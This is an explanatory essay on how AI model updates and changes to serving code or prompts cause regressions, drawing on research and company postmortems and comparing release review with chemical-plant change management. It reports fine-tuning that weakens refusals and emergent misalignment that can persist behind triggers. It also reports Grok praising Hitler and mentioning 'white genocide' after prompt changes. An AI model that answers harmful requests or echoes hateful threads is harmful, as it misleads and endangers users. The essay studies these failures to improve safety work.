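Under these payoffs, a better AI can lower a worker's earnings. A worker who knows exactly where the old version fails earns 3.2 cents a round on average. In the worst case, all of the new version's errors fall on objects for which she has learned to trust the AI. Until she notices, she earns $0.65 \times 4 - 0.15 \times 16 = 0.2$ cents a round.

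Performance settled as workers learned the new errors, so part of the harm came from the transition. The researchers set a high penalty for mistakes and invented a task in which nobody had expertise, so the effect may differ in size for doctors or judges. But the same mechanism could make incidents cluster after an update, even when the new version is more accurate.

A supplier might not regard the change as an error. For *Zeno*, Cabrera, Fu and colleagues (2023) interviewed 18 people who build machine-learning systems, including the chief technology officer of a speech-training company. The company had used Google's speech-to-text service until an update stopped the service from detecting filler words such as "um". Many other customers would presumably prefer transcripts without these words, but the company's product needed them, so it switched to Amazon.

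### Training for compatibility

The simplest remedy is to penalise new errors during training. Bansal and colleagues add a term to the loss, the measure of error that training reduces:

$$L_c = L + \lambda_c D$$

Here $L$ is the ordinary loss, $D$ is the new model's loss counted only on examples that the old model got right, and $\lambda_c$ sets how much those examples matter. The researchers tried this on models that predict reoffending, loan default and deaths in hospital, which they first trained on 200 examples and then retrained on 5,000. Without the extra term, the new models predicted better overall but kept only 40% to 76% of the old models' correct answers, depending on the task and type of model. Adding the term let the new models keep somewhat more of those answers with little loss in performance, though keeping even more reduced performance further.

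The same penalty did poorly when Yan and colleagues tried it on large image classifiers. On one dataset it reduced the negative flip rate only from 6.44% to 5.72%, and on another the rate rose from 7.77% to 11.07%. They had more success with focal distillation, which trains the new model to match the old model's outputs, with extra weight on the examples the old model got right. This cut the rate on the first dataset to 2.35% and barely changed the new model's overall error rate, which was 30.47% instead of 30.29%. However, both models in that experiment had the same design and training data, so the update had no improvement to preserve, and copying the old model would have reduced the negative flip rate to zero.

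In *MUSCLE*, Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) applied a similar idea to real language model updates. They fine-tuned each base model for a task with an adapter, a small set of added weights. On HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of language understanding, replacing Llama 1 with Llama 2 raised accuracy only from 72.74% to 72.91%, but 10.27% of the answers went from right to wrong. Their remedy is to train the adapter further, so that it learns from the new model on the tokens it already predicts correctly and from the old model on those it gets wrong.

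The method cut new errors by 41%, to 6.1% of answers. Accuracy also rose to 79.53%, which by itself leaves less room for new errors. Measured against the number expected by chance, the reduction is about 21%. The method also helps less when the new model is much better than the old one. When Microsoft's Phi 1.5 replaced Phi 1, accuracy on the same test more than doubled, and the method removed only about 5% of the new errors. When Phi 2 replaced Phi 1.5, new errors rose by about 8% with the method.

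In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) compared five pairs of successive open models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on six benchmarks. They calculate the negative flip rate as a share of the old model's correct answers, so the rate in the example of 1,000 tasks would be 7.5% instead of 6%. By this measure, the rate ranged from 2.6%, when Qwen3 replaced Qwen2.5 on school mathematics, to 55.2%, when version 0.3 of Mistral's 7B model replaced version 0.2 on harder mathematics. Average accuracy rose in both cases.

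The 55.2% is high largely because the old Mistral model had only 449 correct answers to lose. The 248 it lost are about 5% of the 5,000 problems in the test. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with 3,000 questions in the study, between 7% and 12% of all answers went from right to wrong. These flips were mostly on questions where the old model had been unsure, so many of its correct answers there may have been lucky guesses. On one of the two programming tests, the old model's confidence predicted which answers would flip little better than chance.

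An operator that could predict the new errors could send those requests to the old model, though this can also lose answers that only the new model gets right. Sheng and Lu tried sending 10% of requests back in three cases. Only one case showed a clear gain, of 1.8 percentage points, or about three of the 164 programming problems in the test. They chose the predictor for each case after seeing the results, so an operator that had to choose in advance would probably do worse.

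### Weakened refusals

Models also learn during training to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning can make them less likely to do so, according to the summary of earlier work in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), which proposes a benchmark for fine-tuned models.

Fine-tuning on harmless data could weaken a model's refusals, possibly because the same weights produce both its refusals and its other replies. If a company fine-tunes a model on thousands of polite, helpful replies to customers, every example rewards doing what the user asks. Unless the company mixes in some refusals, nothing in the data trains the model to keep refusing harmful requests. Even a drop in the refusal rate from 99% to 95% means the model answers five times as many harmful requests.

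A safety score for the fine-tuned model alone would not reveal the loss, because the original model may have had the same weakness. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* therefore measures the shift from the original model to the fine-tuned one on eight kinds of misbehaviour. It also compares each model fine-tuned on data meant to cause misbehaviour with one fine-tuned on a matched harmless dataset, to separate the effect of the data's content from the effect of fine-tuning itself. If refusals weaken equally in both models, the harmful content did not cause the weakening.

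### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can also make it misbehave on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues reported it in 2025 after fine-tuning models on material such as insecure code.

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B, an open model, on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. Its score on a separate honesty test fell less, from 56.3% to 46.2%, so the apparent damage depends on the test. Adjusting the model's activations towards honesty as it ran raised its honesty score above that of the original model, but even the better of two versions of this adjustment left 20.8% of answers misaligned.

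Researchers disagree about how general the effect is. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* describes it as robust across model families, sizes and fine-tuning methods, even with a single rank-1 adapter, which is close to the smallest change fine-tuning can make. However, Schreiber and Goldstein tested 12 open models in 2026 and found consistent misalignment across repeated runs in only two, according to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026). The misalignment was concentrated in the largest models. If larger models are more susceptible, experiments on small open models may understate the risk for larger commercial ones.

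Small differences in the data might explain some of the disagreement. The experiments in *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also produced misalignment through narrow fine-tuning, but the misalignment was highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training data. At first, a few examples of good behaviour appeared to cure it almost immediately. The researchers then found that differences in response length explained most of this effect. When they evened out the lengths without changing the meaning, the models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. A developer who tested such a cure without controlling for length might have released a model that was easy to misalign again.

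Misalignment scores are also uncertain. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* cites 2026 work in which the measured rate shifted substantially when researchers re-scored the same answers with a different judge or threshold. The researchers also found that the usual measure does not separate misalignment from a general loss of capability, so a model that gives bad advice because it has become less competent can count as misaligned.

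Misalignment also varies across test questions, so the choice of questions affects the result. Zhang and colleagues used the model's activations from before the narrow fine-tuning to predict which questions would score badly. If this works on commercial models, developers could use it to choose which questions to test most heavily after an update.

Attempts at repair can leave some of the problem behind. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* describes a 2026 study by Dubiński and colleagues of three mitigations used in production. All three reduced misalignment, but some remained and appeared only in response to particular triggers, including harmless prompts. Schreiber and Goldstein found that stopping the training early removed the misalignment in one model but only suppressed it in another. Wichers and colleagues studied other kinds of unwanted behaviour and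 found that a preventive prompting method made two of six models more willing to produce the behaviour on request. A repair is itself a transition, and a developer that repeats only the test that exposed the original fault could miss what is left.

### How often commercial updates fail this way

None of these experiments measures how often commercial updates fail. Researchers who study emergent misalignment choose data they expect to cause harm, then measure how much it causes. The 40.7% figure is the share of one model's answers after one such fine-tune, not the share of updates that go wrong. Commercial developers normally train on a much broader mixture of data and test the result before release, which should make such failures rarer, although the GPT-4o update passed its tests.

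Studies of negative flips examine real successive models, but they count wrong answers on benchmarks, and most wrong answers never become incidents. They also cover small open models, partly because some measurements require access to a model's internals.

Practitioners may also not know how often their own updates cause unintended changes. All 18 people interviewed by Cabrera and colleagues update their models, but eight do no systematic testing of specific behaviours. The others tend to run tests inconsistently and in different tools, so they often lose the record of how earlier versions performed.

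OpenAI rolled back one of the five major updates it had made to GPT-4o by May 2025. That is a failure rate of 20%, but with so few updates the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.5% to 72%. The count also includes only failures serious enough for a public rollback, and people look at these five updates mainly because one of them failed.

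## How changes around the model cause failures

Those five GPT-4o updates all changed the model's weights. A system can also start to misbehave when its weights stay the same but engineers change the serving stack, harness or system prompt around the model.

The best-documented cases are faults in Anthropic's serving stack in August and September 2025, changes to Claude Code's harness and prompt in March and April 2026, and the return of old instructions to Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, in July 2025. All three accounts come from the companies responsible, which had an interest in how their failures looked. Outsiders have been able to check only parts of each account.

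### Anthropic's serving stack, August and September 2025

The routing error of August 2025 sent some Sonnet 4 requests to servers that Anthropic was preparing for a context window of a million tokens, which would let the model work from far more text at once. The misrouted requests got worse answers. The load-balancing change of 29 August unintentionally sent more short requests to these servers, raising the share of misrouted requests from 0.8% to 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August.

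These percentages understate how many people had a problem, because someone who sends many requests has many chances of reaching the wrong server. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in this period had at least one message misrouted. If each request had an independent 0.8% chance of being misrouted, a user would have a 30% chance of at least one error after about 45 requests ($1 - 0.992^{45} \approx 0.30$). The requests were not independent, however, because once the wrong server had answered a user, it was likely to receive the follow-up messages too. Some people therefore had long runs of poor answers while others noticed nothing, which made their reports seem to contradict each other. Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September and finished extending it to Amazon's cloud on 18 September.

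Engineers introduced a second fault on 25 August by deploying a misconfiguration to servers that use Google's TPU chips. A performance optimisation then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely. A few users who asked a question in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of the answer, and some code contained obvious syntax errors. The fault affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September. Customers who reached Claude through other companies' platforms did not have this problem, which is good evidence that the models themselves were sound.

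The remaining fault dated from December 2024. To choose each token, the sampling code ranks the candidates by probability and discards the least likely ones. Anthropic's larger models run across tens of chips, so the chips have to coordinate to rank the candidates.

The models calculate these probabilities in a 16-bit number format, which holds only two or three significant digits. The TPU's vector processor works natively in 32 bits, and the compiler (the program that translates engineers' code into instructions for the chip) may convert some steps to 32 bits to save time. Two steps can then have different values for the same probability. As a simplified example, suppose the best candidate has a probability of 0.4012, which the 16-bit format rounds to 0.4004. If one step sets the cut-off at 0.4012 and another compares the rounded value with it, the best candidate falls below the cut-off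 and is dropped.

In December 2024 Anthropic found that the most probable token sometimes disappeared when the temperature was zero, a setting at which the model should always pick that token. Engineers added a workaround. In August 2025 they traced the problem to a mismatch in precision and rewrote the sampling code to remove the mismatch. They believed this fixed the root cause, so they also removed the workaround. The postmortem gives both 25 and 26 August as the release date of the new code.

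However, the workaround had been hiding a different fault in approximate top-k, an operation that quickly finds the *k* most probable tokens. Ranking every token is slow, so an approximate method might instead divide the tokens into groups and keep only the most probable one in each. This can lose the second most probable token overall if it shares a group with the most probable, but it should never lose the most probable token. Because of a compiler bug, Anthropic's version sometimes returned completely wrong results, which could leave out even the most probable token.

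The bug appeared only with certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests that a chip processes together). It also depended on which operations ran before and after it, and on whether debugging tools were switched on. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic confirmed the bug in Haiku 3.5 and rolled that model back on 4 September. It rolled back Opus 3 on 12 September after users reported matching symptoms. It also rolled back Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although engineers never reproduced the bug there. They then switched from approximate to exact top-k, after finding that the exact version was no longer prohibitively slow.

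InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes software engineer Mike Hearn, who criticised an apparent lack of unit tests (automated checks of one small piece of code). Such a test would be a sensible addition, but it would have caught this bug only if it happened to use an affected batch size and configuration.

Anthropic's understanding of the incident changed over several weeks, and its first notice left out most of what had happened. In that notice, which the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog, Anthropic said that a rollout of the inference stack had degraded Opus 4.1 for some requests for 56.5 hours between 25 and 28 August. In a September notice quoted by Willison (2025), it reported a separate bug in Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4. The full postmortem of 17 September described three faults, the earliest of which had begun almost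 three weeks before 25 August.

### Claude Code, March and April 2026

Claude Code sends each request with an effort level, which affects how long the model reasons. When Anthropic introduced Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it set the default to high, and for some users the model reasoned for so long that the program seemed frozen. On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default to medium. In its internal tests, medium effort had produced slightly worse results but much faster answers on most tasks.

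Users complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent, although nothing had malfunctioned. Anthropic added notices and a selector to make the effort setting more visible, but most people stayed on medium effort. The company restored high effort on 7 April and called the earlier change the wrong trade-off.

A small average loss in performance can be a large loss for some users. Suppose medium effort makes no difference on 90% of tasks but lowers the success rate by 20 percentage points on the hardest 10%. The average success rate would fall by only two points, but it would fall by close to 20 for a programmer who uses Claude Code mainly for hard problems. Anthropic has not published results by difficulty, so this is only a possible explanation for the gap between its tests and its users' experience.

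The second change concerned the model's memory of its own reasoning. Claude Code normally keeps this reasoning in the conversation history so that the model can see why it made earlier edits. Anthropic's servers also cache the conversation, which makes the next request cheaper and faster. After a period of inactivity, they drop it from the cache and must process the whole conversation again when the next message arrives. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team said that, in an extreme case, a user with 900,000 tokens of context who returned after an hour's break would use a significant percentage of their usage limit on one message.

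On 26 March Anthropic released a change meant to reduce this cost. When a user returned after more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to clear the older reasoning once and then continue as before. Because of a bug, it also cleared reasoning on every later turn, so the model had only its latest block of reasoning instead of all its reasoning since the user returned. If the user sent a message while the model was using a tool, the model lost even its reasoning about the current task.

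The model became forgetful and repetitive, and it chose tools oddly. The repeated deletions also stopped requests from matching the cache. Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected, so a change intended to save them money probably cost them more. Engineers took more than a week to find the cause and fixed it on 10 April.

The bug involved the interaction between Claude Code, the API and the model's reasoning feature, and it had got through several human and automated code reviews. Anthropic later gave the faulty code to its automated reviewer, along with the other code repositories needed to understand it. The reviewer found the bug when running on Opus 4.7 but not on Opus 4.6.

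The third change was the cap on reply length. Opus 4.7 tends to write at length, which Anthropic says makes it smarter on hard problems but uses more tokens. On 16 April, the company added a line to Claude Code's system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final replies to 100 words unless the task needed more detail. Internal tests had shown no regression, and a formal review would have relied on the same results.

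Engineers withdrew the line on 20 April because scores on one evaluation dropped 3% for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The Opus 4.6 result is especially informative because that model was not new and the line was meant for a different one. The evidence is still thin, since Anthropic did not name the evaluation or give its margin of error. The company has since told its developers to apply model-specific changes only to the model they are meant for.

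One user, Stella Laurenzo of the chip company AMD, analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude was reasoning less deeply and more often editing before it had researched the problem. InfoQ considers these symptoms a close match for Anthropic's three causes. But according to Techzine's *Debate over Claude's performance heats up among Developers*, she dated the decline from the start of the year, about two months before the first of the three changes. Either something else was also wrong, or her measurements partly reflected something other than quality. Anthropic had made the model's reasoning less visible in the interface, though Cherny said this did not affect how the model worked.

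InfoQ also reports a user's claim that instructions to be brief remained in the prompt after Anthropic withdrew the cap. The phrase the user quotes, "short and concise", was not in the withdrawn line. The claim therefore suggests that other instructions also encouraged brevity, but it does not show that the reversal failed. The presence of other such instructions would fit Anthropic's remark that the cap did harm in combination with other prompt changes.

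### Grok in 2025

Grok had two incidents involving its system prompt before the one in July. In February 2025, it briefly refused to use sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin said an employee had changed the prompt without asking anyone for confirmation (Fortune, 2025).

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone made another unauthorised change, which directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Grok began to mention "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about baseball, animals and taxes (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). The replies stopped within a few hours, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, but xAI took more than a day to explain them.

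xAI already had a review process for prompt changes, and said that someone had circumvented it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). The company promised to prevent employees from editing the prompt without review and to publish its prompts. It also promised a team to watch for bad answers around the clock, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* (2025).

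Less than two months later, Grok failed again. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, xAI updated code upstream of the bot, and the update unexpectedly added a set of instructions that xAI had stopped using. On 8 July Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI disabled the bot after the update had been live for 16 hours, according to the company's statement, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). xAI also said that the cause was independent of the underlying language model.

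Engineers tested the instructions and blamed three lines: a statement that Grok was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct, an instruction to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and an instruction to reply like a human and keep the reply engaging. xAI concluded that in a thread containing hate speech, these lines led Grok to match the earlier posts when it should have refused. In a friendly thread, the same lines might produce only friendly replies, so a test on ordinary posts could easily miss the danger.

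Another possible cause is a deliberate edit to Grok's published prompt. Over the weekend of 4 July, as Czopek describes, xAI told Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. In its statement, xAI blamed only the deprecated instructions. According to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), the company removed the newer directive on 8 July, the same day it disabled the bot. Both possible causes disappeared at almost the same time, so we cannot tell from Grok's recovery which mattered more.

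Later events give xAI's explanation some support. On 15 July the company brought back a prompt that allowed politically incorrect answers, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*, so it evidently did not regard that instruction as the main cause. But xAI's statement included no data from its tests. The historian Angus Johnston called the company's explanations "easily falsified" and rejected the idea that users had simply manipulated the bot, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The old and new instructions probably both contributed, because both encouraged Grok to give offence.

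Independent evidence shows that Grok's prompt alone can change its answers. The Decoder reports that the New York Times asked Grok 41 political questions through its API, using system prompts from different dates. Grok declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016 when given the 16 May prompt, but named the left when given a July prompt that told it to be politically incorrect. By 11 July, prompt updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions. Some of this could be chance variation between answers, but the pattern matches the direction of the edits.

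The safeguards xAI promised in May would have done little to prevent the July failure. In May an employee evaded the review of prompt changes, but in July the instructions arrived through a code change. Publishing the prompt let journalists notice the edit of 4 July, but it could hardly have alerted them to instructions that xAI itself did not expect Grok to receive.

### How changes combine

The eight changes at Anthropic and xAI lasted from a few hours to more than six weeks.

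| Change | Released | Reversed or fixed | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 routing error | 5 August 2025 | 4–18 September | 30–44 days |
| Corrupted output on TPUs | 25 August 2025 | 28 August (Opus), 2 September (Sonnet 4) | 3–8 days |
| New sampling code without the workaround | 25 or 26 August 2025 | 4 September (Haiku 3.5), 12 September (Opus 3) | 9–18 days |
| Lower default effort in Claude Code | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 34 days |
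| Repeated clearing of reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 15 days |
| Cap on reply length | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 4 days |
| Unauthorised Grok prompt | 14 May 2025 | 14 May | A few hours |
| Deprecated Grok instructions | 7 July 2025 | 8 July | 16 hours |

xAI ended its failures fastest, probably because anyone on X could see them. Claude's poor answers were scattered over private conversations, and Anthropic's evaluations were too insensitive to pick them up.

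Overlapping faults also make it harder to test a suspected cause by reversing it. When Anthropic restored high effort on 7 April 2026, the bug that cleared the model's reasoning stayed active for three more days. Suppose one fault spoils 10% of sessions and another independently spoils 8%, so that together they spoil 17.2%. If engineers repair the first, 8% of sessions are still bad and users keep complaining, so the engineers might wrongly conclude that the repair failed.

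OpenAI had a similar difficulty in October 2025, when it investigated complaints about its programming agent, Codex. According to OpenAI's *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (2025), engineers found several small problems rather than one large fault. These included older hardware that performed slightly worse and a loss of accuracy when Codex repeatedly summarised a long conversation. A sampling bug also made the model switch languages mid-answer in fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

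To narrow the search, the engineers removed more than 60 feature flags, switches that turn parts of a system on or off, and began removing 80 more. Sixty switches that can be set separately have $2^{60}$ possible combinations, about a billion billion. Most of these combinations never occur and most switches do not affect each other, but nobody can test enough combinations to be sure which switches do.

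A change that is harmless on its own can also make an older fault much worse, as Anthropic's load-balancing change did. A reviewer who examined only that change would have found its small size reassuring and had little reason to object.

Both keeping and deleting old code or instructions can cause failures. xAI could have avoided its July failure by deleting the deprecated instructions when it stopped using them, but Anthropic exposed the compiler bug by deleting an old workaround. The workaround was still running and had an effect that the engineers who wrote it did not know about, whereas the Grok instructions had no effect until the update brought them back. Deleting unused material is therefore usually safer than leaving it in place. Removing code that still runs deserves as much testing as adding new code, even if its original purpose is gone.

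Differences between internal and public versions can hide a fault from the people best placed to fix it. Many of Anthropic's staff used a version of Claude Code meant for testing new features. An internal experiment with message queues made the reasoning bug harder to reproduce. Anthropic also tested public builds, but an unrelated change in how Claude Code displayed reasoning suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. The company has promised that more of its staff will use the exact public version.

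OpenAI also moved all internal use to the setup that customers had during its Codex investigation, but it still missed a fault. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, Fitch (2026), an outside developer, traces this fault to a security measure that reached users on 1 October 2025. The measure changed the environment variables (settings that programs read from the computer they run on) for the commands Codex ran. Some tools then fell back to other behaviour with no obvious error message. Fitch reported the cause on 8 January 2026, 99 days after the release and more than two months after OpenAI published its investigation. The fault appeared only in release builds on computers with certain settings, so staff who used the public version could still miss it if their computers were set up differently.

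## Reviewing a change before it is made

Anthropic's reviewers approved the code that kept deleting Claude's reasoning, and xAI already had a review process when an employee edited Grok's prompt without permission. AI companies review changes, but the testing ranges from weeks to almost none. The chemical industry tries to make review consistent through a practice called management of change. According to Mundy's *Flixborough 50 Years On*, few people appreciated the idea in 1974, when an improvised pipe led to the destruction of a chemical works.

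### The bypass at Flixborough

On the evening of 27 March 1974, staff at the Nypro works near Scunthorpe in England found a leak in Reactor 5, one of six reactors in a row that processed cyclohexane, a liquid much like petrol, at 155°C and high pressure. The leak came from a crack about six feet long. Managers met the next morning and decided to remove Reactor 5, join Reactors 4 and 6 with a bypass pipe, and restart the plant. The Department of Employment's *The Flixborough disaster* (1975), the report of the official Court of Inquiry, says that nobody at the meeting saw the bypass as more than a routine plumbing job. The works engineer had left earlier that year and the company had not replaced him, so no mechanical engineer on site had the standing to object.

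The reactor openings were 28 inches wide, but the largest suitable pipe on site measured 20 inches. The openings were also at different heights, so the pipe needed two bends. At each end it joined a bellows, a flexible section that lets pipework expand. The engineers checked that a straight pipe of this size could take the flow and the pressure, but they did no calculations for the bent pipe or the bellows. Their only drawing was in chalk on the workshop floor. At working pressure, the bellows were under a thrust of about 38 tonnes. Because the two ends were out of line, this thrust tended to buckle the pipe and push the bellows sideways. The bellows manufacturer's guide warned against this arrangement without proper supports, but nobody consulted it.

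The engineers then tested the bypass for leaks at 9 kg/cm², below the 11 kg/cm² at which the plant's safety valves opened. A strength test to the British Standard would have gone above 11 kg/cm², which the Court thought would almost certainly have broken the assembly. The plant was running again less than four days after the meeting.

The bypass held for two months. It failed on 1 June, as operators were restarting the plant after another repair, and the escaping vapour exploded and killed 28 people. Investigators still disagree about what set off the failure. *Flixborough (Nypro UK) Explosion 1st June 1974*, a summary by the British safety regulator HSE, says a fire on a nearby pipe may have come first, a possibility the Court had rejected as too improbable. A companion article in The Chemical Engineer's *Flixborough 50 Years On* series describes tests in which water mixing with hot cyclohexane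 suddenly raised the pressure by almost 4 bar. Whichever explanation is right, the company had restarted the plant with a pipe of unknown strength.

The Court thought the wish to resume production had led people to overlook a risk, and that no one had taken one knowingly. Waiting to find out why Reactor 5 had cracked would have kept the plant shut for several days, and someone might have used that time to look at the bypass properly. The Court recommended that engineers design, build, test and maintain every modification to the same standards as the original plant.

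The crack came from an earlier change that nobody had recognised as one. Staff had sprayed cooling water on the reactor to dilute a small leak, and nitrates in the water had corroded the steel. Mundy thinks a review might not have caught this. The reviewers would have needed a chemist who knew what was in the water and an engineer who knew what nitrates do to steel.

### What the US rule requires

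In the United States, 29 CFR 1910.119 makes management of change a legal duty for plants that hold more than set quantities of dangerous chemicals. Under paragraph (l) of the rule, which appears in eCFR's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, employers must have written procedures for changes to chemicals, technology, equipment, operating procedures and facilities. Before any change, the procedures must address five matters:

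- the technical basis for the change
- its effect on safety and health
- modifications to operating procedures
- the time period the change needs
- the authorisation it requires

The employer must also tell the relevant workers about the change and train them in it before restarting the affected equipment. If the change makes the plant's safety information or operating procedures out of date, the employer must update them. Paragraph (l) does not specify who has to authorise a change or which tests to run, so two plants can comply and still differ greatly in how well they review changes.

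The rule exempts replacement in kind, defined as a replacement that satisfies the design specification. A mechanic can swap a worn gasket for one of the same specification without a review. The Flixborough bypass would not have qualified for this exemption, although the people who installed it might have thought it did because they regarded the job as plumbing.

A separate paragraph requires the employer to carry out a pre-startup safety review for a new plant, and for a modified plant if the modification changes the safety information. The review must confirm that the equipment matches its design, that operating and emergency procedures are adequate, that the management-of-change requirements have been met and that training is complete. CCPS's *Startup Hazards* (2005), a one-page advice sheet for plant workers, also recommends a pre-startup review after major maintenance, and a management-of-change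 review before anyone alters a startup procedure.

Management of change is a review of the plan, while the pre-startup review is a check of what people actually built. An AI company needs both, because the system it approves may not be the one its servers run. Someone who reviewed only the code update behind Grok's failure of July 2025 might have missed the old instructions. An engineer who printed the complete text the model was about to receive and compared it with the approved prompt would have seen them.

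The rule has no heading for staff changes. Mundy argues that companies should review those too, given the vacant works engineer post at Flixborough, but says the industry still does so inconsistently.

### What happens if someone skips a step

Management of change depends on someone imagining what could go wrong, and process engineers have a systematic way to do this for written procedures. A team takes each step in turn and works out what would happen if a worker skipped it or did it wrongly. The team assumes that people will sometimes depart from the procedure, and looks for enough safeguards to prevent an accident when they do. Bridges and Clark stress that this is the purpose of the review, rather than checking that the procedure is correct.

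One of their examples is a refinery procedure for a loss of cooling water. In one step, the operator shuts off the feed to two reactors. If the operator misses one, that reactor keeps filling without cooling, and the reaction may run out of control. The team also noticed that the written procedure had the operator close the feed valves before stopping the pump, which could damage the pump, and they recommended swapping the two steps. Operators were typically already using the safer order, but a new operator might have followed the written one.

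The same method works on a model release. The table uses a simplified release with five steps.

| Step | If someone skips it | If someone does it wrongly | Possible safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Assemble the weights, prompt, settings and serving code | Servers run a mixture of old and new parts | Old instructions return, as with Grok in July 2025 | Compare the full assembled prompt and settings with the approved ones |
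| 2. Run evaluations | Nobody knows what the change did | Staff test an internal build that differs from the public one | Block any release that lacks results for that exact build |
| 3. Obtain authorisation | One employee can change the answers all users get, as with Grok in May 2025 | The approver sees only average scores | Require a second person's approval in the release software |
| 4. Release to a small share of traffic | All users meet a fault at the same time | The trial is too short to expose a rare fault | Set a minimum trial length in advance |
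| 5. Widen to all users and tell support staff | Two versions stay in use and users' reports conflict | Support staff do not know what changed or when | Keep a dated log that support staff can search |

Software can prevent most skipped steps, but a step done wrongly is harder to deal with. This is particularly true of step 2, because testing the wrong build still produces normal-looking results. Bridges and Clark advise teams not to analyse checking or verification steps, because these will turn up anyway as safeguards for other steps. That advice seems wrong for a model release, where evaluations may be the only safeguard before a bad model reaches its first users, whereas a chemical reactor with a missed check may still have a relief valve.

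For the most hazardous procedures, Bridges and Clark replace the two questions with seven or eight "guide words", including "less", "out of sequence" and "as well as". "As well as" means that the worker does the step correctly but something else happens too. A team applying it to step 1 would consider whether a new prompt might reach models other than the intended one. This happened in April 2026, when Anthropic's cap on reply length, written for Opus 4.7, also reached Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

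The analysis is fairly quick. After an explosion in 1989, a team at the Phillips polyethylene plant in Pasadena, Texas, applied the seven guide words to about 700 steps in two and a half weeks of full-time meetings, or about nine minutes a step. At that pace, analyzing a five-step release would take under an hour, and it would need repeating only when the release procedure changed. But the analysis finds mistakes in how a release is carried out, not flaws in the change itself.

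### The 25-word limit, heading by heading

Anthropic's cap on reply length was a bad change that its engineers seem to have delivered as planned, apart from the two extra models. Anthropic's account has enough detail to apply the US rule to it.

*Technical basis.* To make Opus 4.7 less wordy, Anthropic used all three methods it had: training, prompting and a better display of the model's reasoning. A reviewer could have asked whether training and the better display would have been enough without prompting, since Mundy lists failure to study all the options at the start as a common mistake. Anthropic also knew that the model's wordiness made it smarter on hard problems, so there was already reason to suspect that a limit on words might reduce that ability.

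*Effect on safety and health.* For a programming tool, the nearest equivalent is the quality of the code and the harm that bad code could do. Weeks of testing had found no regression, but a reviewer could have spotted a possible problem in the prompt's wording. Final replies could exceed 100 words if the task needed more detail, but the 25-word limit on text between tool calls had no such exception. The prompt contained no instructions for cases where the model needed more space, such as 60 words, to work out its next step.

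Under operating procedures, engineers would have had to record which models received the line. This is the most likely place for a reviewer to notice that the line applied to two older models, which did not have the problem it was meant to solve.

The line could have had an expiry date, perhaps the next model release, when someone would check whether it was still needed. This would have made no difference, because users noticed the fault within days.

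Anthropic has not said who approved the line. A more senior approver would have seen the same clean test results and probably approved it too.

*Informing and training staff.* If support staff had known about the limit, they could have considered it when complaints arrived. But Anthropic released the new model on the same day, and most people would probably have blamed the model first.

Anthropic says that the line did harm in combination with other prompt changes. A pre-startup review would have checked whether the tests covered the final prompt with all of those changes. Anthropic has not said whether the tests did.

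A review under these headings would probably have approved the limit. It would have had a good chance of exempting users of the two older models, and a smaller chance of adding an exception to the 25-word limit. A reviewer could have stopped the change altogether only by asking for the broader evaluations that Anthropic ran afterwards, which the rule does not require.

Even the right evaluation might have missed the effect. One evaluation eventually showed a 3% drop. Suppose this was a fall in the success rate from 70% to 67%. To have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, with separate samples for each prompt, engineers would need about

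$$n = \frac{7.85\,(0.70 \times 0.30 + 0.67 \times 0.33)}{0.03^2} \approx 3{,}760$$

attempts with each prompt. With 500 attempts each, the chance of detecting it is only about 18%. Running identical tasks with both prompts would reduce the number needed. "No regressions" can therefore mean that a change is harmless or that the test was too small, and a review can add something by making the team say how small a drop its tests could have detected.

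### Where the comparison with chemical plants is weak

The knowledge that would have prevented the Flixborough disaster already existed. It was in the manufacturer's guide, and any mechanical engineer could have multiplied the pressure by the area of a 28-inch opening to estimate the thrust on the bellows at about 35 tonnes. A review would have worked by getting the right person to look. In April 2026, by contrast, nobody at Anthropic knew that the 25-word limit did harm until somebody ran the right test. No theory predicts from the wording of a prompt how a network's answers will change, so a review of a model change can decide what to measure but can't replace the measurement with a calculation.

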